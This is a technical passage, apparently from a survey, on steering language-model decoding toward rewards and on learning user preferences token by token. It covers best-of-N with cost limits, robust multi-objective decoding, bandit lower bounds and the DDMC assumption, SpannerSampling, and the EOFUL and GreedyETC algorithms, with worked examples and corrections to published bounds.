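In experiments with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, best-of-N exceeded the cost limit when λ was below its calibrated value, while higher values met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. When separate reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts, the calibrated Llama system (λ = 0.6) balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other decoding method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, but Safe RLHF, which trains with the same kind of cost limit, did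 better overall. However, GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-N almost the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so it may have been judging general quality.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

A weighted average can hide a poor result on one objective. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 on both. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead maximise the lowest expected reward. With a KL penalty, the problem is

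max over π, min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ · E[rᵢ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. An imagined opponent chooses the weights and puts them on whichever objectives the response serves worst. For fixed weights, the best π has the usual closed form. Substituting it leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, so a standard solver can find the optimum.

The developer needs a scorer for each objective before deployment, but the decoder computes the weights during generation. Son and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards and win rates than other decoding methods on tasks with up to ten objectives, using little more computation than ordinary Controlled Decoding.

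The method requires rewards on comparable scales, because adding an arbitrary constant to one Bradley–Terry reward can change which objective counts as worst. A builder should first anchor each scale, for example by setting the base model's average to 0 and an acceptable standard to 1.

### A procedure for choosing the weight

These methods replace one setting with others: β for pessimism, B and α for shaping, τ and β for LARA. All of them still need a test on real output, such as the sweep that Qu and colleagues ran for T-POP. A practical version is:

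1. **Collect prompts** that resemble those expected in use, and keep some aside for a final check.
2. **Try a range of settings**, starting with no steering and roughly doubling the strength each time. Change only one setting at a time.
3. **Record the steering reward and the distance from the base model.** For a decoder that samples tokens, add up log(π(a | s) / p(a | s)) along each response and average over responses to estimate the KL divergence. For one that always takes the top-scoring token, track the base model's average log-probability per token instead. For best-of-N, log N is an upper limit.
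4. **Score the responses with a judge that played no part in steering**, such as human raters or a reward model trained on different data. Compare them with unsteered responses in random order, and count ties separately from wins.
5. **Stop where the independent score turns down.** With 300 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about six points, so small differences between settings mean little. If several settings are within the margin of the best one, choose the one closest to the base model.
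6. **Check the chosen setting on the reserved prompts**, and repeat the sweep whenever the base model, the reward model or the type of prompt changes.

In the best-of-N example, a sweep over 1, 8, 100 and 1,000 samples would stop at 8, although the steering reward is highest at 1,000. The pattern of scores also indicates what has gone wrong:

| Steering reward | Independent score | Likely cause | Next step |
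|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changes | Barely changes | Steering is too weak, or the scorer can't tell candidates apart | Raise the weight, then check the scorer |
| Rises | Rises | The reward is still a useful guide | Continue the sweep |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | Lower the weight, cap the reward or improve the reward model |
| Falls | Falls | Over-steering | Lower the weight |

The choice of judge can change the result. Wang, Lin and colleagues had two reward models, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The models disagreed on 40 percent of response pairs and chose the same best response for only 20 percent of prompts. A drop in one judge's scores may therefore reflect how that judge differs from others, and a second judge or a small sample of human ratings can help check this. When the setting trades helpfulness against safety, the builder should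 score the two separately, because a judge that combines them, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done, may miss the effect.

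## Why learning an unknown preference needs assumptions

The steering methods described so far take the reward as given. When a system has to learn the reward from users' scores, as in the tokenized bandit, success depends on assumptions about the user's utility or the base model. Shin and colleagues give two proofs that learning can be hopeless without such assumptions.

### A good response hidden in a tree

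The first proof covers the tokenized linear bandit, where queries change from round to round. Suppose each response consists of L choices between two tokens. For each query, one randomly chosen response has utility 1. The response that differs from it only in the last token has utility 1 − ε, and all other sequences, finished or unfinished, have utility 0. This utility is linear because the first number in the embedding equals the utility, the other numbers are 0, and θ has 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere.

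Every prefix scores 0 until the last token, so nothing tells the system which way to turn. Earlier ratings don't help either, because the next query has a new good response unrelated to the old ones. The system can only guess, and its regret is at least

T · (1 − 1/2^(L−2)).

For T = 10,000, this is 7,500 with four tokens and 9,961 with ten. With 30 tokens, the system would find the good response at most about once in 268 million rounds.

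The system could know θ exactly and still fail, so the obstacle here is finding the good response. Shin and colleagues allow the system to compute the embedding of any text before it commits to a token, but their proof accounts only for what it learns from earlier ratings. With ten tokens, the system could compute the embeddings of all 1,024 responses and choose the one with utility 1. With 30 tokens, a system that computed a million embeddings per round would find the good response in only 0.2 percent of rounds, and its regret after 10,000 rounds would still be about 9,980. The bound therefore applies to systems that can check only a small fraction of the possible responses.

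In the second proof, computation doesn't help. The prompt stays the same, utility need not be linear, and the user's scores are the only source of information. Each finished response is then a separate arm of an ordinary bandit, for which regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable with K arms. With n tokens in the vocabulary, Shin and colleagues state the bound as

min(√(n^L · T), T), up to a constant.

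n^L slightly overcounts the responses because each must end in EOS. With nine words and EOS, there are 820 responses of up to four tokens, 7,381 of up to five and 66,430 of up to six. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 2,900 with a limit of four tokens, 8,600 with five and the maximum of 10,000 with six. With 15 tokens and 30 positions, regret stays proportional to T until T approaches 10³³.

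### The assumptions about utility

Shin and colleagues rule out such cases with assumptions about u, which they define for both finished and unfinished responses. Whether real preferences satisfy these assumptions and whether the problem is still hard under them are separate questions. Below, y:τ means the sequence y followed by the token τ.

**Monotonicity.** If y already ends in EOS, then

u(y:EOS) = u(y), and u(y:τ) ≤ u(y) for every other token τ.

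Extra end tokens don't change what the user sees, and text after an end token never helps. In the proofs, a short response can therefore be padded with end tokens and compared with a longer one position by position.

**Small single-level deviation.** Let o be the best response and a any response that first departs from it at position i. Then

|u(o₁…oᵢ) − u(a₁…aᵢ)| ≤ ε, with ε of order 1/√T.

This assumption means that a wrong token makes little difference when the system picks it. If ε is 0.01, losing ε in each of 10,000 rounds adds only 100 to regret, which is within a √T bound. Shin and colleagues argue that one token hardly changes a long text, and that in a short text the system can avoid bad tokens by choosing among the model's most probable ones. The hidden-response problem satisfies the assumption. Picking a wrong token early loses nothing at that step, because the right and wrong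 prefixes both have utility 0, and picking a wrong last token loses only ε.

**Linear realizability.** There is a fixed vector θ such that

u(x, y) = ⟨θ, e(x, y)⟩

for every query x and every sequence y, where e is the known embedding and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The purpose is to let a rating for one query improve the estimates for all others. With a fixed prompt, the ratings already concern the same utility, so that version of the problem doesn't need linearity. The hidden-response problem satisfies this assumption too.

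**Diminishing distance with more commons (DDMC).** For any two sequences y and z of the same length and any token τ,

|u(y:τ) − u(z:τ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|.

If two prefixes have utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, appending the same token to both can change the utilities to 0.6 and 0.45, but not to 0.8 and 0.2. The condition limits only the size of the gap, so the token could also reverse the order and give 0.4 and 0.6.

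Under DDMC, if the system departs from the best response at one token and falls behind by ε, copying the rest of the best response ensures that it never falls more than ε behind.

DDMC rules out the hidden response. The good response without its last token has utility 0, as does any other prefix of the same length. Adding the good response's last token to both raises the first to 1 and leaves the second at or near 0, so the gap grows from 0 to about 1. Under DDMC, equally long prefixes with equal utility must stay equal when the same token is added to each. If one response reached utility 1 from a prefix with utility 0, every response with the same last token would also have to reach 1. That is half of all responses, so even a guess would often succeed.

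With a fixed prompt, Shin and colleagues use a version that refers only to finished text, since the user can score nothing else:

|u(y:τ:EOS) − u(z:τ:EOS)| ≤ |u(y:EOS) − u(z:EOS)|.

It excludes the second construction in the same way. In that construction, all responses except the best one can have a utility of 0.5, so shorter versions of the responses can't be used to tell which longer one is better.

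**Bounded prefix uncertainty.** The linear version needs one more condition, because the system chooses tokens by the estimated utility of prefixes but receives ratings only for finished responses. Let Σ be a multiple λ of the identity matrix plus the sum of e·eᵀ over the embeddings e of all responses rated so far. The uncertainty of a sequence with embedding e is

w(e) = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e),

which is large in directions that the ratings have not explored. The assumption is that

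w(prefix) ≤ c · w(finished response)

for every prefix of a finished response. The regret bound is proportional to c, so c must grow more slowly than √T.

Suppose there are two features and λ = 1, and the system has rated 99 responses that all have the embedding (0, 1). The uncertainty of another such response is 0.1, but that of a prefix with embedding (1, 0) is still 1. The ratio is 10 and grows with the square root of the number of ratings, so the system never learns which prefixes lead to good responses. Shin and colleagues print the condition with Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, although their proof uses Σ⁻¹. The printed version holds in this example with c = 1, so it doesn't exclude the case it is meant to exclude.

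**DDMC over k tokens.** A weaker form of DDMC compares prefixes only after k shared tokens:

|u(y:a) − u(z:a)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)| for every sequence a of k tokens.

A gap of 0.1 can now widen to 0.3 after one shared token, as long as it returns to 0.1 or less after k shared tokens. This could suit a preference that becomes clear only once a phrase is complete. But the system must look ahead and compare every possible continuation of k tokens. With 15 candidate tokens and 30 positions, a response takes 450 scorings for k = 1, 33,750 for k = 3 and about 4.6 million for k = 5. When k equals L, the condition excludes nothing and the lookahead becomes an exhaustive search. Shin and colleagues only outline how their proofs extend to lookahead.

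### Diminishing distance and diminishing returns

DDMC resembles submodularity, a common assumption in problems where an algorithm builds up a collection one item at a time. A function f on sets is submodular if

f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B)

whenever B contains A but not v. An item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that includes it. DDMC instead compares two sequences of equal length and concerns the distance between them, not what either gains.

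Neither submodularity nor DDMC implies the other. Suppose utility is the number of different topics a response covers, which is submodular. The one-word drafts "food" and "music" both score 1. Adding "food" to both leaves the first at 1, because it repeats a topic, but raises the second to 2. The gap between their scores grows from 0 to 1, which violates DDMC. Now suppose utility is the square of the response's length. Responses of equal length always have the same utility, so DDMC holds, but each new token adds more than the last, which violates submodularity.

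Shin and colleagues cite a result that always adding the best next item achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible value, given monotonicity and a version of submodularity for sequences. They introduce DDMC so that the same greedy rule can come close to the highest value.

### Bandit tree search and smoothness

Coquelin and Munos (2007) studied a closely related problem in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. In each round, a learner starts at the root of a binary tree of depth D and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf. It then receives a random reward whose average depends on the leaf. The value of an inner node is the highest average among the leaves below it.

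A response is also a path through a tree, with a branch for each token and a leaf at each EOS. Shin and colleagues show how to convert the problem of whether any response has a utility of at least A into the problem of whether any leaf has a value of at least A, and vice versa. To turn text into a tree, they give each node n − 1 ordinary children and one leaf for EOS, and assign the response's utility to that leaf. To turn a tree into text, they make each path a sequence of tokens and give the sequence the leaf's value once EOS follows. Unfinished sequences get a utility of 0.

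The conversion preserves the difficulty of the search but not DDMC. If all unfinished sequences score 0 and two leaves at the same depth have different values, adding EOS to both sequences widens the gap between their scores from 0. An algorithm that relies on DDMC therefore isn't guaranteed to solve the tree problem.

A learner can treat every leaf as an arm, but its regret bound then grows with 2^D. UCT, a popular shortcut, applies the upper confidence bound rule at each node, using the average reward of all earlier paths through it. This average can be far below the value of the node's best leaf. In an example by Coquelin and Munos with D = 20, a learner that leaves the best path at the first step gets 0.95, and the reward falls by 0.05 for each further step it stays on the path, reaching 0 if it leaves at the last step. It gets 1 only if it follows the path to the end.

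Coquelin and Munos calculate that a variant of UCT with wider margins would take more than 10^156,837 rounds to find that leaf. But they add the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 + … when their recursion gives 1 + 2 + 4 + …, and with the correct sum the bound falls below one round. UCT can still miss the best option, though. In a later version of *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2014) tested it for ten million rounds on a function with a broad lower peak and a narrow higher one, and it got stuck on the lower peak.

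Their own algorithm, BAST, relies on smoothness. In the 2007 version, this means that for every node i at depth d and every leaf j below it,

μᵢ − μⱼ ≤ δ_d,

where μ is the value and δ_d is a known limit that usually shrinks with depth. The later version requires this only along one best path. BAST adds δ_d and a margin for noise to a node's average reward, which gives a ceiling on its best leaf. When the ceiling falls below what the learner can expect elsewhere, BAST stops visiting the branch, even if it has never tried most of the leaves.

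Suppose D = 20 and a branch that begins at depth 3 falls 0.5 short of the optimum, with δ₃ = 0.1. By the later paper's formulas, BAST visits this branch at most about 780 times, with 95 percent confidence. If the learner treats the branch's 131,072 leaves as separate arms, the corresponding limit is about 62 million visits.

Smoothness limits how much the outcomes below one node can vary. DDMC compares different branches and requires a token to have similar effects after different prefixes, but it doesn't require knowing the limits δ_d. Shin and colleagues describe smoothness as the stronger and more direct assumption, but it doesn't imply DDMC. If two equally good prefixes end up 0.01 apart after the same token, DDMC fails even though the tree may be very smooth. Conversely, suppose an output is worth 1 or 0 depending only on its last token. DDMC then holds, but every inner node has leaves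 worth 0 and leaves worth 1 below it, so smoothness holds only with δ_d = 1 and doesn't help BAST.

### Relying on the base model

Foster and colleagues need no assumptions about the utility of unfinished responses. They assume that reward differences between full responses are linear in d known features. They use the base model to narrow the search, so its coverage affects only the computation required.

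Their lower bound applies even with a single prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1 and coverage of up to C, an algorithm must either request ratings for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)).

The proof uses the rare good response mentioned earlier. Its feature vector is the unknown preference vector θ*, and every other response has feature vector 0. The algorithm can sample from the base model or from a version tilted towards any vector θ it proposes, but it receives a response's features only after sampling it.

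For example, let d = 4,096 and β = 1/16, and suppose the base model produces the good response with probability e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. Tilting towards θ multiplies the odds by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). With the right θ, the probability rises above 99.9 percent. A random θ hardly helps, because in 4,096 dimensions its dot product with θ* is typically only about 1/64, which raises the probability from 0.034 to 0.043 percent.

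The bound is also most informative at these values of d and β. With d = 4,096, the bound never exceeds e⁸, or about 3,000 samples before constants. At β = 0.02, its last term is only 2.3. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can, in general, avoid the samples that coverage requires, but it doesn't show that strong steering with an embedding of ordinary size must take billions of samples.

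### How SpannerSampling works

SpannerSampling has two phases, search and exploration, and uses the base model only as a source of samples.

1. **Search.** For each prompt, the algorithm draws pairs of responses from the base model. It computes how uncertain the reward difference within each pair is, using the same kind of measure as w above. It discards pairs below a threshold. When it finds one above, it requests both ratings, stores the pair and moves to the next prompt.
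2. **Fit.** It estimates θ from the differences between the ratings collected so far.
3. **Explore.** For a new prompt, it draws one comparison response from the base model and a second from a steered policy, which favours responses with a higher estimated reward than the comparison. If the stored pairs leave a difference too uncertain, the algorithm treats it as 0.
4. **Repeat.** It requests ratings for both responses, adds them to the data and returns to step 2. At the end, it picks one of the steered policies at random.

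The number of ratings in the search phase stays limited because each stored pair reduces the uncertainty in its direction. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the differences lie along 100 separate axes. Each axis then needs 99 pairs, so the algorithm stores at most 9,900, however many pairs it draws.

Coverage determines how many responses the method has to draw from the base model. If the target policy makes some responses C times as likely as the base model does, the search needs on the order of C draws to find the directions that matter. The steered policy generates each response by rejection sampling from the base model, which also takes about C draws. Setting uncertain differences to 0 limits this number, because otherwise a wrong estimate of θ could favour responses much rarer than those the target policy requires.

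With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error ε no larger than β, SpannerSampling requests on the order of d²/(βε) ratings and draws on the order of C·d⁴/(β⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithms. The sample count matches the lower bound in its dependence on C, but the other factors are enormous. For d = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give ten million ratings and C · 10¹⁶ samples. Deployment also takes a lot of computation, since each response shown to a user still requires about C draws.

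Foster and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to spend this computation during generation. Many training methods draw all their trial responses from policies proportional to p(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), where φ is the list of features. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about hard computing problems, no such method can keep both the number of ratings polynomial in d and 1/β and the running time polynomial in d and e^(1/β). SpannerSampling achieves both by discarding uninformative pairs and ignoring uncertain rewards.

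*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reduces the computation needed for coverage by applying SpannerSampling to a series of increasingly difficult tasks, each starting from the policy learned for the one before. If ten stages each have a coverage of 8, the computation adds up to about 80 instead of multiplying to 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion. With a frozen model, however, each stage would have to sample its starting policy by rejection from the stage before, and the computation would multiply again. The reduction therefore seems to depend on training the model between stages.

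### When coverage of single tokens is enough

The second algorithm of Foster and colleagues, whose running time depends on token-level coverage, requires a further assumption. At every position h, the KL-regularised optimum must have the form

π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(sa)⟩ / β),

where s is the prefix, a is the next token, φ_h is a known list of features for prefixes and θ_h is an unknown vector for that position. By the exact next-token rule, this means that β · log V(sa) is linear in the features, apart from a term that is the same for every candidate token. The features must therefore show how good the completions of a prefix are.

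The earlier example with first tokens A and B shows why a linear reward for the full response is not enough. If A and B have the same features and only the finished responses differ, the reward can still be linear, but no θ₁ can raise B's probability from 0.2 under the base model to the optimal 0.556. Shin and colleagues' hidden-response problem also fails the condition because all its prefixes have the same embedding.

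When the assumption holds, the algorithm works backwards from the last position to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of informative prefixes and estimates θ_h from ratings of full responses that continue them. Both the number of ratings and the running time are polynomial, and the number of ratings doesn't depend on coverage. Neither depends on vocabulary size, so an action can be longer than a token, such as a step in a proof. Foster and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept, and its polynomial bounds have much larger exponents than those of SpannerSampling.

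An approximate score for prefixes is not always enough for efficient sampling. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers samplers that can continue any prefix and score it with a reward model. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with length, whether they have no reward model or an approximate one whose scores at successive tokens are inconsistent by a limited amount.

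The four learning problems thus require different things:

| Requirement | Tokenized bandit, linear | Tokenized bandit, fixed prompt | SpannerSampling | Token-level algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity and small deviation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linearity | Utility of every prefix and response | No | Reward differences between full responses | Optimal policy at every token |
| DDMC | Yes | Yes, for finished text | No | No |
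| Bounded prefix uncertainty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good coverage for fast computation | No | No | Of whole responses | Of single tokens |

A builder can roughly estimate coverage before collecting any ratings from users. If testers find nothing suitable among 300 responses from the base model to a typical prompt, suitable responses probably make up less than 1 percent of its output. Any method that samples whole responses would then need more than a hundred draws, on average, to find one.

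## Learning the preference one response at a time: the two bandit algorithms

Shin and colleagues' algorithms avoid those draws by building each response token by token. EOFUL, short for "excessive optimism under the face of uncertainty", is for the linear version of the tokenized bandit. GreedyETC, which combines greedy decoding with "explore then commit", is for the version with a fixed prompt. The guarantees for both algorithms depend on the assumptions about utility described above.

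### Adding the frozen model to the embedding

When the frozen model is partly right about what a user wants, utility is the mixture γ · v(p) + (1 − γ) · f introduced earlier, with v known and f unknown. If f is linear, so that f(x, y) = ⟨θ, e(x, y)⟩, the system must learn both the preference vector θ and the mixing weight γ.

A small change of notation turns them into one. Append the known part to the embedding, and the weight to the vector:

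e′(x, y) = [e(x, y), v(p(x, y))]

θ′ = [(1 − γ) · θ, γ]

Utility is then ⟨θ′, e′(x, y)⟩, where only θ′ is unknown. This is the tokenized linear bandit problem with one extra feature, so an algorithm for it learns the taste and the weight together.

In the concert example, suppose the embedding has a single feature, which is 1 for a candid answer and 0 otherwise. Let v be the probability itself and γ = 0.25. "It dragged" has the extended embedding (1, 0.175) and "Great fun" has (0, 0.36). The unknown vector is (0.75, 0.25), which gives a utility of 0.79 for "It dragged" and 0.09 for "Great fun".

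After the reduction, the same assumptions have to hold for the combined utility, including the part that comes from the frozen model. The regret bound also assumes that embeddings and θ′ have length at most 1. A common choice for v is the log-probability, which is about −21 for a 30-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5. Dividing v by 21 keeps the embedding small but makes the last entry of θ′ 21 times larger.

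### EOFUL step by step

EOFUL adapts LinUCB, the standard upper confidence bound method for linear bandits. It keeps an estimate θ̂ of the preference vector and a region C of vectors that are still plausible given the ratings so far. (Below, θ and e stand for the extended versions where the reduction is in use.)

1. Before the first round, set θ̂ to zero, Σ to λ times the identity matrix, and C to the zero vector alone.
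2. When a query arrives, start an empty response.
3. For each candidate token, find the highest utility that any vector in C gives to the prefix with that token added. Append the token with the highest result, and repeat until the token is EOS.
4. Show the response and collect one rating, r.
5. Add e·eᵀ to Σ, where e is the embedding of the finished response, and compute the new estimate θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ · (r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + …) from all ratings so far.
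6. Redraw C as the set of vectors θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β.

The estimate in step 5 is a ridge regression. It fits the ratings by least squares, with a penalty of strength λ that pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few ratings. The region in step 6 is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the ratings have explored and wide in the others. Its size in round t depends on

β = σ² · (2 + 4d · log(1 + tL/d) + 8 · log(4/δ)),

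where σ limits the noise in a rating, d is the number of features, L is the maximum length and δ is the tolerated chance that the true vector ever falls outside the region.

Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many vectors, but the answer has a closed form, which Brantley and Kakade, in *Linear Bandits*, a set of lecture slides, give for LinUCB:

score = ⟨θ̂, e⟩ + √β · w(e), with w(e) = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e).

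The first term is the estimated utility and the second is a margin for uncertainty. EOFUL is optimistic both in adding this margin to each prefix's estimate and in assuming that the prefix with the best score now will lead to a good finished response.

An implementation has to clear the response between rounds and add EOS when the response reaches the length limit, because the printed pseudocode does neither. Shin and colleagues also treat λ as a constant, which can make the ellipsoid too small when the ratings have little noise. Suppose λ = 1 and σ = 0.01 in a two-feature problem, and the first response has embedding (0, 1) and receives a rating equal to its true utility, 0.8. With L = 3 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is 0.4 and the margin is about 0.05, so the upper confidence bound is about 0.45, well below the true utility. Brantley and Kakade avoid this by setting λ = σ²/W², where W is an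 upper limit on the length of θ.

### One round with two candidate words

Suppose the prompt is "How was the concert?", the response so far is "It", and the only candidates for the next word are "rocked" and "dragged". The two features are enthusiasm and candour. "It rocked" has embedding (1, 0) and "It dragged" has (0, 1). EOS follows automatically and leaves the embedding unchanged. The user's true vector, which the system doesn't know, is (0.6, 0.8).

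The system has collected nine ratings. Eight were for enthusiastic responses, with an average of 0.6, and one was for a candid response, which earned 0.7. With λ = 1, Σ has 9 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is therefore

θ̂ = (4.8 / 9, 0.7 / 2) = (0.533, 0.35).

The penalty acts like one extra rating of zero in each direction, so it halves the estimate for candour, which has only one rating, and hardly changes the estimate for enthusiasm. With L = 3, σ = 0.13 and δ = 0.05, the formula for β gives √β = 1.00 in round ten.

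| Word | Estimate | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocked | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| dragged | 0.350 | 0.707 | 1.057 |

EOFUL picks "dragged" despite its lower estimated utility because the system has little evidence about candour. A purely greedy learner would have picked "rocked" and learned almost nothing.

The user rates the response 0.85. The second diagonal entry of Σ rises to 3, and the estimate for candour rises to 1.55/3, or 0.517. Its margin falls to about 0.58. In the next round, "dragged" scores about 1.10, so EOFUL picks it again, and the candour estimate keeps moving towards the true value of 0.8.

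In a longer response, the same calculation takes place at every position.

### The computation behind each response

Generating a 30-token response with 15 candidates per position requires 450 scorings. Each scoring requires a new embedding, and each margin requires a product with a d × d matrix. For d = 4,096, the matrix products take about 17 million multiplications per candidate and 7.5 billion per response.

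To save computation, Shin and colleagues suggest a method from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) that recomputes the optimistic vector only when the determinant of Σ has grown by a chosen factor. The determinant measures how much the system has learned from the ratings. In a test with two features, this method took about 350 times less computation, with similar regret.

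The saving is much smaller with a large embedding. If the chosen factor is 2 and λ = 1, the number of updates over T rounds is at most d · log₂(1 + T/d). For 10,000 rounds, this limit is 24 with two features but about 7,300 with 4,096. Reusing one optimistic vector is also a problem, because EOFUL's candidates change with every prefix, and a vector that is optimistic for one set of candidates may not be optimistic for the next. A builder can instead keep the estimate and the ellipsoid fixed between updates, but still has to compute a margin for every candidate.

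### The regret bound and how the proof works

Under the assumptions, with δ = 1/T, Shin and colleagues state that EOFUL's regret is at most of order

cL · √(dT · log T),

where c is the constant that limits how much more uncertain a prefix can be than the finished response. The proof has five steps.

**Equalise the lengths.** The proof pads the chosen response and the best response with end tokens until both have L tokens.

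The level-k regret is the utility of the first k tokens of the best response minus the utility of the first k tokens chosen. At k = L, it is the loss for the whole round.

If we add the k-th token of the best response to the first k − 1 tokens that EOFUL chose, we get a hypothetical prefix that ends in the same token as the best response's k-token prefix. By DDMC, the gap between these two prefixes is no larger than the gap one position earlier.

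**Split the loss.** The level-k regret has three parts: the gap between the best prefix and the imaginary one, the true utility of the imaginary prefix minus EOFUL's optimistic score for the prefix it chose, and that score minus the chosen prefix's true utility. DDMC limits the first part. If the true vector lies in the ellipsoid, the second is at most zero, because EOFUL could have chosen the imaginary prefix and preferred another. The third is at most 2√β · w for the chosen prefix. Each position therefore adds at most one estimation error to the loss. (The published argument covers only the case where the best prefix is ahead at every position, which leaves a gap.)

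The condition on prefixes lets us replace each prefix's uncertainty with c times that of the finished response, so a round loses at most 2√β · (1 + cL) · w. The sum of w² over all rounds grows slowly because each rating reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. With one feature, λ = 1 and embeddings of length 1, the squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to only 9.8 after 10,000 rounds. With d features, the sum is at most of order d · log T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the total loss.

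The same reasoning applies when the utility is known. With no estimation errors, choosing the best-scoring token at each position loses only the ε allowed for the first wrong token. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes the work as explaining when simple decoding rules such as greedy decoding can be effective.

The stated bound, however, leaves out part of the dependence on d. The last line of the proof treats β as a constant, but the formula for β contains 4d · log(1 + tL/d). Substituting it gives a bound of order

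cLd · √T · log T,

which is larger by a factor of about √(d log T). Apart from c and L, this is the rate that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove for ordinary linear bandits. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) learns a reward with d features from pairwise comparisons and proves that regret there must grow at least in proportion to d√K over K rounds. That limit doesn't carry over directly to the tokenized bandit, which has further assumptions, but Shin and colleagues' proof doesn't use those assumptions to remove the extra factor.

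### GreedyETC: testing one position at a time

GreedyETC is for a prompt that never changes, such as a common customer question that needs one good standard answer. It doesn't estimate a vector. It tests each possible next token directly by showing people short responses:

1. Start with an empty response.
2. For each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, add the token and EOS to the current prefix, show the result in N rounds and average the ratings.
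3. Keep the token with the highest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen token is EOS or only the final EOS fits within the length limit.
5. Show the finished response in every remaining round.

For the concert prompt, the system would first show the one-word replies "It", "Great" and "Purple", N times each. Suppose their average ratings were 0.1, 0.3 and 0. GreedyETC would keep "Great" and never try "It dragged", even if "It dragged" had a utility of 1. DDMC would then require "Great dragged" to be worth at least 0.8, because adding the same word to "It" and "Great" can't widen the 0.2 gap between them.

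The number of tests N involves a trade-off. Testing takes up to nLN rounds, in which users mostly see fragments. Too few tests, on the other hand, can lead the algorithm to commit to a poor token that it never reconsiders. With high probability, every average along the chosen path is within √(2 log T / N) of the true utility. As in the proof for EOFUL, DDMC stops an early mistake from growing, so each position adds at most twice this error. Together with a negligible term for the chance that an average is further off, regret is at most

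nLN + 2LT · √(2 log T / N).

Shin and colleagues set N = T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3), which gives a bound of order

nL · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3).

This is the rate in their theorem. The abstract, even in the published conference version, instead gives L · √(T^(2/3)), which equals L · T^(1/3). That can't be right, because even a two-armed bandit has worst-case regret of order √T. Over a billion rounds, T^(1/3) is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is a million.

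The recommended N is also larger than necessary when the vocabulary is large. Minimising the expression above gives an N smaller by a factor of about n^(2/3), and the bound then grows with n^(1/3) instead of n. With n = 10, L = 30 and all constants included, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret after about 280 million rounds instead of about 1.2 billion.

If there are only a few possible responses, the ordinary UCB rule, which treats every complete response as an arm, has a better guarantee. The table shows roughly how many rounds each method needs before its regret bound falls below the maximum possible regret, for a vocabulary of nine words and EOS. The estimates ignore constants and use Shin and colleagues' choice of N.

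| Maximum tokens, including EOS | Complete responses | UCB over responses | GreedyETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 820 | 7,300 | 880,000 |
| 6 | 66,430 | 910,000 | 3.2 million |
| 7 | 597,871 | 9.6 million | 5.3 million |
| 30 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 540 million |

GreedyETC therefore has the better bound only from about seven tokens onwards, and only if its assumptions hold. UCB does not require DDMC or small deviations.

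### When the bounds become informative

Setting EOFUL's stated bound equal to T, the largest possible regret when utility lies between 0 and 1, shows that it becomes informative only after about

T = c²L²d · log T

rounds, ignoring constants. With d = 4,096, L = 30 and c = 1.25, the largest ratio that Shin and colleagues measured in their experiment, this is about 10⁸. A person who rated 100 responses a day would need almost 3,000 years. A service with a million ratings a day would get there in about three and a half months, but only if all its users had the same preference vector.

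Restoring the missing dependence on d raises these numbers greatly:

| Features, d | Rounds by the stated bound | Rounds with β included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170,000 | 44 million |
| 100 | 2.0 million | 7.2 billion |
| 4,096 | 106 million | 22 trillion |

Using fewer features is thus the most effective way to strengthen the guarantee. But utility has to be linear in the features that remain, and ten numbers are less likely to capture a person's taste than 4,096. The abstract gives the rate as L√T, as do Qu and colleagues when they build on this work, but that version leaves out the effect of the embedding's size.

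GreedyETC's bound doesn't depend on an embedding, but with n = 10 and L = 30 it needs about 5 × 10⁸ rounds on a single prompt. Over 10,000 rounds, the recommended N is 973, so the algorithm would spend 9,730 rounds choosing the first token and run out before it could choose the second.

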